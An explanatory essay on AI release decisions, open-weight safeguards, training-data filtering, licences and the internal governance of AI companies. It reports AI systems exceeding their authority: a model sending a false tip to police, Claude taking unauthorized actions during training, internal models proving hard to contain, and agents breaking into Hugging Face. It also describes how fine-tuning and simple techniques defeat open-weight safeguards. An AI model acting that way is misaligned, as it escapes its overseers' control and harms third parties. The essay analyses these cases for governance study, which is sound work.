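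A tester may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to remove this worry by taking the choice of testers away from the developer. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have unusually deep access, but a handful of organisations can't replace the thousands of researchers who would examine a published model.

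Caution can also serve as publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell draws attention to how good it is. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delays, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. In September, after an earlier essay by Amodei on slowing down, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

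A company can profit from a sensible precaution, so a rising share price doesn't reveal its motive. A more useful test is whether outsiders can confirm the danger. They mostly couldn't for GPT-2, but the evidence for Mythos Preview is better. Simon Willison, a software developer with no part in the programme's results, judged the restriction necessary on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Even VulnCheck, a critic, credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Those are only about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers are known to have exploited just two of the 442, so the danger was real but perhaps less dramatic than the launch suggested.

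### Models that stay inside the company

A model withheld from the public can still cause harm, because the developer's own staff may use it extensively. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and data generation. Anthropic called the model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*).

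An unreleased model can still act on the outside world. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from one of Anthropic's own tests, although the model involved was already on sale. At the start of September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had paused part of its training because of such actions. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

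Restricted release deals mainly with misuse by outsiders. It does little about a model that exceeds its instructions, and nothing about theft of the weights. It may even add to the risk if a company privately uses its best model to build a stronger one, while the public and most researchers cannot discover its faults.

Limits on internal use address this more directly. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggests.

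## What happens to safeguards when a model can be downloaded?

A developer that hosts a model can filter requests, ban accounts and switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy elsewhere, where filters are optional and the developer can't monitor accounts.

A downloaded model keeps the effects of its safety training, but further training can reverse them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights, have consistently undone earlier attempts to make safeguards tamper-resistant. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

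The Chinese company Z.ai's release of its GLM-5.3 model is a recent example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights, which Z.ai published on 28 August.

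A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the UK's AI Security Institute also reported, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests with two earlier open-weight models.

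A developer that finds a flaw after publication can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch or delete the old copies. AISI describes the risk from a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible. It also counts this permanence as a benefit, since a hospital that builds a service on a downloaded model knows the developer can't alter or retire that copy.

The size of the best models limits who can run them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for running that model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Home computers have far less memory than that, but a criminal group can rent the hardware.

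### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for a downloadable model. If the model never learns the dangerous material, it has no hidden knowledge for later training to bring back, so a user would have to teach it the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out text about biology that could serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filter first searched for technical terms, then sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier that judged the whole document. About 92% of documents were kept without going to the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

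One version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, it removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% for the two-stage version, so the classifier had judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Filters on training data involve the same tradeoff between recall and false positives as filters on requests, but false positives in training data mean that the model learns less ordinary biology.

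Gaps in a model's knowledge were harder to measure than expected. The standard test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version that never shows the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

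Before O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models, the best safeguards added after training had worked about as well as filtering the training data. The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on harmless encyclopaedia text, but the filtered models stayed ignorant of the subject after the same training.

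These results are impressive, but the tampering lasted only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded laboratory could try for much longer. The models were also small and had no training as chatbots or agents, so the experiment can't show how a filtered model of today's size would behave.

Filtering does not help when a user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given the relevant text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. This argument works well for a single fact, but less well for a capable agent that could read 500 papers and combine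 them into a plan.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could use this weakness by filtering the training data and then connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data for harmful material, but when the study appeared, none had published exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

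### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, after removing material related to cyberattacks from the training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

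Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes it possible to measure their effect. The test asked each model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
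| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

If no data had been removed, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The timing of the removal probably explains part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with more post-training, so Moonshot made its cuts after K3 had already learned a great deal. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed security content from a later stage of general training and security tasks from the reinforcement learning.

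The subject also matters, because a developer can probably keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a model more easily than it can make a model good at programming but bad at finding bugs. Much of the biology in *Deep Ignorance* consists of facts, which a filter can find and remove. Hacking depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Z.ai had a similar experience. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains to post-training and says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

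Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how long the reduction would last if someone trained the model further. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found in their models is poor evidence that this reduction would last, because those models had never learned the missing material.

Outside testing suggests the remaining ability is substantial. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated computer networks and called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

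Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures, which would show whether cuts made earlier in training work better.

### Licences and use policies

A developer can attach legal conditions to a download. A licence gives people permission to use, copy and modify the model. Only about a fifth of the most popular open-weight models also come with an acceptable use policy, and many of those policies would be hard to enforce.

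A model's licence often permits uses that its policy forbids. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which were designed for ordinary software. The Apache licence grants broad rights without limiting the purpose of use, and it already lists the conditions for passing the work on, so it leaves no room for a separate rule against, say, surveillance. The omission is deliberate, because the accepted definition of open-source software forbids licences that exclude a field of activity.

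Alibaba, for example, releases most of its Qwen models under the Apache licence but has a separate usage policy. A company that used Qwen for a purpose the policy prohibits could argue that the licence allowed it.

The company could also say that it had never heard of the policy. A policy that restricts use usually binds people only if they accepted it or had fair notice of it, whereas the Apache licence needs no one's agreement because it only gives permission. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that nobody has to open. The Qwen policy is in an even weaker position because the model cards don't link to it.

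The licences may also lack a legal basis. They rely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, but an algorithm sets a model's weights. No court has settled the question.

Some developers avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into their own licences, as Meta does for Llama. Chae and colleagues recommend licences designed for open-weight models, with a standard use policy built in. This would resolve the conflict and better inform users of the restrictions, but developers still couldn't see what people do with their copies. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

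Better licences would mainly influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. That would still help, because these companies build many of the products people use. A licence is unlikely to deter fraudsters, who are already breaking the criminal law.

### Marginal risk and the case for publishing weights

Because publishing a model's weights removes so many safeguards, supporters of open weights need to show that the benefits are worth the loss. Their best argument starts from what a release adds to existing dangers.

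*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first describes a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then considers how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The next steps are to examine the evidence that open models make the threat worse and to assess how easily people could defend against the increase. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

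Suppose criminals send 1,000,000 fake invoices a month using existing tools, and a newly published model would raise this to 1,050,000. Even if they write 400,000 of the invoices with the new model, the marginal risk is 50,000 invoices, because they would have sent the other 350,000 anyway using existing tools. If email providers can block most of the increase, the harm is smaller still.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images of real people, so the framework doesn't always support release.

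Open release has large benefits as well as risks. Researchers need the weights to study how safeguards fail inside a model. Much of what is known about shallow safety training and emergent misalignment comes from experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and *Deep Ignorance* is useful to other researchers because its models are public. If developers alone could run such experiments, outsiders could not check the results.

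Open weights also limit the power of a few large companies. An organisation can run a model privately, so a clinic doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider. Customers can also leave a provider that raises its prices. Open models can cost less to use, which helps both customers and attackers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

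Open models can help defenders. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small firm that wasn't invited to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Moonshot's Kimi for this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

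### The case for withholding weights above a threshold

Evidence about marginal risk can become outdated quickly, and a published model can't be recalled when it does. The 2024 judgement about software flaws is an example. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned these into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

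Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with the wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October. Attackers can use hosted models too, so the wave is not clear evidence against open weights, but it weakens any argument that relies on the harm being hypothetical.

Those who favour withholding argue that releasing a model too early is worse than releasing it too late. A developer that waits too long can still publish after users have lost some months of benefit, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to depend on credible evidence that the risks are manageable, with tighter access for models that don't meet that standard. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

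This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the marginal-risk framework critics must provide evidence that a release would make things worse. Critics should have to provide that evidence for a model that writes slightly better emails, but if a model might help a novice make a pathogen, waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for the first attack. So the disagreement is largely about how dangerous a model has to be before the burden shifts to the developer.

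A fixed threshold would also prevent small increases from adding up. Suppose a rule instead allowed any open-weight model that scored at most five points above the best one already available. Each release could then raise the limit for the next. On Moonshot's hacking test, developers could go from Kimi K3's 33.3% to K3.1 Pro's 81% in ten releases without breaking the rule.

The baseline also depends on the test. DeepSeek's model did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, which suggests publishing K3.1 Pro added little risk. Results from AISI's simulated networks suggest it added more, because K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 there.

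In the same article, Papadatos replies to Delangue's point about defence that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each is right about some targets, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in an emergency, while most hospitals depend on suppliers for their software.

In practice, it is hard to get every developer to respect a threshold. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, but it is unclear how these rules would apply to a general-purpose model like Kimi.

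Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that voluntary caution is spreading. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called it the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying the release of model weights on safety grounds. Anthropic's tests suggest that the delay achieved little, which is unsurprising if the company spent it strengthening safeguards that users could get around.

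### How much time a restriction buys

When one developer restricts a dangerous model, the protection lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Estimates of how long that takes differ, partly because they measure different abilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI uses its own index and a separate one for cybersecurity, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI runs its own hacking tests.

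| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 average to May | General | Best available | 4 |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The last figure is the time between the release of Mythos 5 in June and the publication of Kimi's weights in November. Barry's estimate came before those weights were available, so the gap in cybersecurity may now be somewhat less than six months.

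The gap also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared since. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily. The figures also exclude private models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with those models, which would give them more time than the table suggests.

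Glasswing is a real case to compare with these estimates. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days later. Fasano and colleagues treat that release as the end of the head start. But GLM-5.3 had not caught up in everything, since KIberblick reports that on Z.ai's own figures it was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them.

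How much a few months help depends on how quickly people can use them. Suppose every organisation updates a certain system once a year, with the dates spread evenly, and a fix is ready on the first day of the restriction. A quarter of the organisations would have the fix after three months, and a little over half would have it after six and a half months. A restriction of either length would help many of them but leave a large group exposed when the open-weight model arrived.

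The fix is rarely ready on the first day, as Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software showed. Paying someone to read the reports and write the fixes would help those projects more than restricting a model for another month. Lee's attacks on Firefox exploited a later delay, between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A software company can shorten that delay whether or not anyone restricts a model.

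## How do these practices fit into AI ethics inside companies?

Filters, model cards and delayed releases depend on someone inside the company having the time to work on them and the authority to insist on them. Large technology companies began creating jobs for this work in earnest in the late 2010s, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in the 2016 US election. Their titles usually include "responsible AI", "ethics" or, more recently, "safety".

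### From principles to routines

At first, companies mostly published principles. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. The sets broadly agreed on values such as fairness, but left it unclear what an engineer should do differently.

Companies then attached routines to the stages of product development. An impact assessment comes first, ideally before anyone builds anything, and lists whom the system might affect and what could go wrong. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. A launch review weighs the results, and incident reporting covers what goes wrong after release. For example, *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed misuse it had disrupted, including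 a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

Large developers typically divide the work as follows, though titles and details vary.

| Stage | Work | Usual owner | Owner's power over the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Impact assessment | Product team, with ethics or legal staff | Advises |
| Training | Data selection and safety training | Research teams | Can report that the model isn't ready |
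| Before launch | Red-teaming | Safety team or contractors | Advises |
| Before launch | Content filters | Safety or "trust and safety" team | Sets thresholds |
| Before launch | Model card or system card | Research, policy and legal staff | Advises |
| Launch | Staged, restricted or full release | Head of product or chief executive, sometimes with a board committee | Decides |
| After launch | Monitoring and incident reporting | Security, legal and trust-and-safety staff | Can ban users, but usually needs an executive to withdraw a model |

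In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe data scientists under time pressure who add filters to a general-purpose model and treat them as the main protection instead of a backup. They advise legal and governance staff to ask what the filters don't cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, and they describe filters as mostly simple word-matching, which is out of date for a developer like Anthropic. Their questions still apply to any filter, and a system card is a natural place to answer them.

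The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, covers the whole process and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company wants to build a drawing app for children on the original Stable Diffusion. To map the risks, its staff would write down that children might see violent pictures. To measure them, they would test the model's filter and find that it does not screen for violence. To manage them, someone would have to decide whether to add another filter or drop the app, and governing includes settling in advance who makes that decision.

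ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers similar topics but sets requirements that an outside auditor can certify a company against. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have top management review the results. A certificate confirms that the company runs this process, not that its products are safe. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The makers of the drawing app could therefore follow every step, record that the filter misses violence, and still release the app.

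### What ethics staff told researchers

Three interview studies describe how these routines work in practice. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and also did fieldwork in the industry. They call most of these people "ethics owners", because companies use "owner" for the person responsible for a project across departments. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff.

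Launch deadlines caused much of the difficulty for ethics staff. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious change would delay the release. Few colleagues were hostile. One woman told Ali and colleagues that teams seemed open to her suggestions but said they had no time before launch. A director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

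Performance targets made ethics work harder. Companies judged employees on measures such as revenue, clicks and launches, and ethics staff could seldom prove that their work improved any of these. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who agreed to test a model for fairness asked what score to aim for, such as 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor research specified one.

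In many companies, nobody was clearly responsible for AI ethics work. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go live. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

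Some staff changed how they talked to colleagues. One rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, a news organisation known for its investigations, found out. These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on how persuasive the staff were and whom they knew, so a company might handle two similar risks differently.

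Metcalf and colleagues trace the problems to common industry beliefs that talented people can solve any problem, that the solution will be technical, and that the market sets the limits. They worry that checklists built on these beliefs give the impression that a company has finished with ethics. They compare this to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures and gradually come to accept signs of a fault as normal. A developer could make the same mistake by accepting a filter that lets slightly more through at each launch.

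The studies are small, and the researchers found many interviewees through referrals, which may have favoured people with complaints. But many people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst cases may be missing. None of the studies measured how often a review changed or stopped a product. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented, though a few ignored recommendations were enough for an auditor to be counted.

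### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Interviewees also described risks to their careers, and many of those Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru. Gebru, who had led the proposal for datasheets, ran Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had led the proposal for model cards. In 2020, Gebru and several co-authors submitted a paper on the risks of large language models to a conference, and Google told her to retract it.

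MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft of the paper, which covered the energy that training consumes, the bias in data from the internet, and how easily fluent text can fool people. The draft also argued that relying on datasets too large to document is inherently risky. Large language models were already central to Google's search business.

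Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints an email from Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper but had received Gebru's a day before the deadline. He said it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that she be told the names of everyone he had consulted, and Google declined to meet them and accepted her resignation.

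Gebru described a different process in her email. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months they had only asked her for updates. A senior manager then ordered her to retract it within about a week. She heard the objections only when her manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written them. According to VentureBeat, Gebru said she had not offered to resign. She said Google fired her over the email, in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because leaders faced no accountability.

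Outsiders can't determine whether Gebru resigned, but they can partly check the objections to the paper. The draft had 128 references and did mention some work on efficiency and on measuring bias, though it argued these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's account doesn't explain why this paper received unusual scrutiny, though he may be right about the two-week rule. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

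Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that she had used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and that the company had locked her out of its network five weeks before the dismissal. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes Google's explanation that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's dismissal, and a union at Google's parent company had said it was concerned that Mitchell's suspension was retaliation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more readily against a critic.

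Google placed its AI ethics teams under another executive, Marian Croak, and announced policy changes, including tying executives' pay to diversity goals. It didn't publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's departure. The dispute also matters for system cards, because employees write them under the same kind of management control, and readers can't tell what a manager removed.

### Who can stop a launch

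Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how to reorganise an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, to have a veto that nobody could overrule.

False alarms add up when many people have a veto, as they do when filters are stacked. Suppose 20 people each have a veto, and each would wrongly block 5% of harmless products. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless product has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of being approved. A company would probably do better to give the veto to a few people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch.

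In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). That September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and gave it the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left such decisions to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

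Outsiders find it hard to judge how such a committee uses its power. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a committee's successes are mostly invisible. Outsiders can more easily question its approvals. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had deployed its Astra model weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though it had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. The office also asked about the committee.

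### Company commitments under pressure in 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. It promised regular public reports on risk instead.

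The argument has some force, since leading companies are only months apart. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. On 18 November, the day before the company's stock market debut, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on a remedy.

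Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases and the delay to its next training run. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Within a year, the company had withdrawn a promise to pause and later paused anyway. Its written commitments were a poor guide to its conduct, which this time was more cautious than they required. Nothing in the earlier change suggests that the company would feel bound to pause again.

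At OpenAI, the dispute concerned safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it.

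OpenAI says an investigation found that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid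 to speak.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold the details, but until it releases them, nobody outside the company can check either account. Whichever account is right, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell how openly they may talk to an evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less.

In August, OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls it the third safety structure the company has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. According to the article, the timing doesn't prove a connection with the Hugging Face break-in. A company can continue the same work in other teams, but the people Ali and colleagues interviewed found that they lost knowledge and working relationships in reorganisations.

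### Evaluators with employee-like access

One remedy is to embed outsiders in the company who don't depend on its managers for promotion. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research had argued that outsiders usually see a model too late, since external tests often cover only the final version, shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo would benefit from more demand for evaluators, but the break-in supports its point about timing.

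Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives some of the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including one that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
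|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Limited by agreed rules, for four months |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | Apollo publishes reports and may explain the limits of its work |

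In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of four assessors, including METR, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The dismissed researchers had worried that OpenAI might use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing METR's access. OpenAI has not ended that work, but narrower access is harder to rule out.

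Redactions are a weakness, because a company could use them to hide an embarrassing result as well as a dangerous one. Apollo's right to explain its limits offers some protection, since readers at least learn that something is missing. Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Embedded evaluators would have helped with several problems that ethics staff described. The evaluators can examine a model before the launch deadline, and their careers don't depend on the company's targets. But they have no veto, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The companies also agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and could decline to renew it.

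### Disclosure to investors, protection for staff, and liability

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, published draft disclosure recommendations in 2026 to help companies decide what to say about AI in financial, sustainability and other public reports. Wallace, who works for the partnership, and Allison-Hope, who advises it as a consultant, explain the thinking behind the recommendations. They want companies to publish comparable information on a regular schedule and to choose it based on the decisions readers have to make.

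They suggest that readers often need to know who in management and on the board is responsible for risk. System cards seldom include this information, which would help outsiders work out who could have stopped a launch. But much of their work is for investors, whose interests don't always match the public's. A filter that misses more abuse of one group of children than of others may have no visible effect on profits. Investors have also heard general warnings before. Metcalf and colleagues quote a 2018 filing in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that ethical problems with AI might hurt its revenue.

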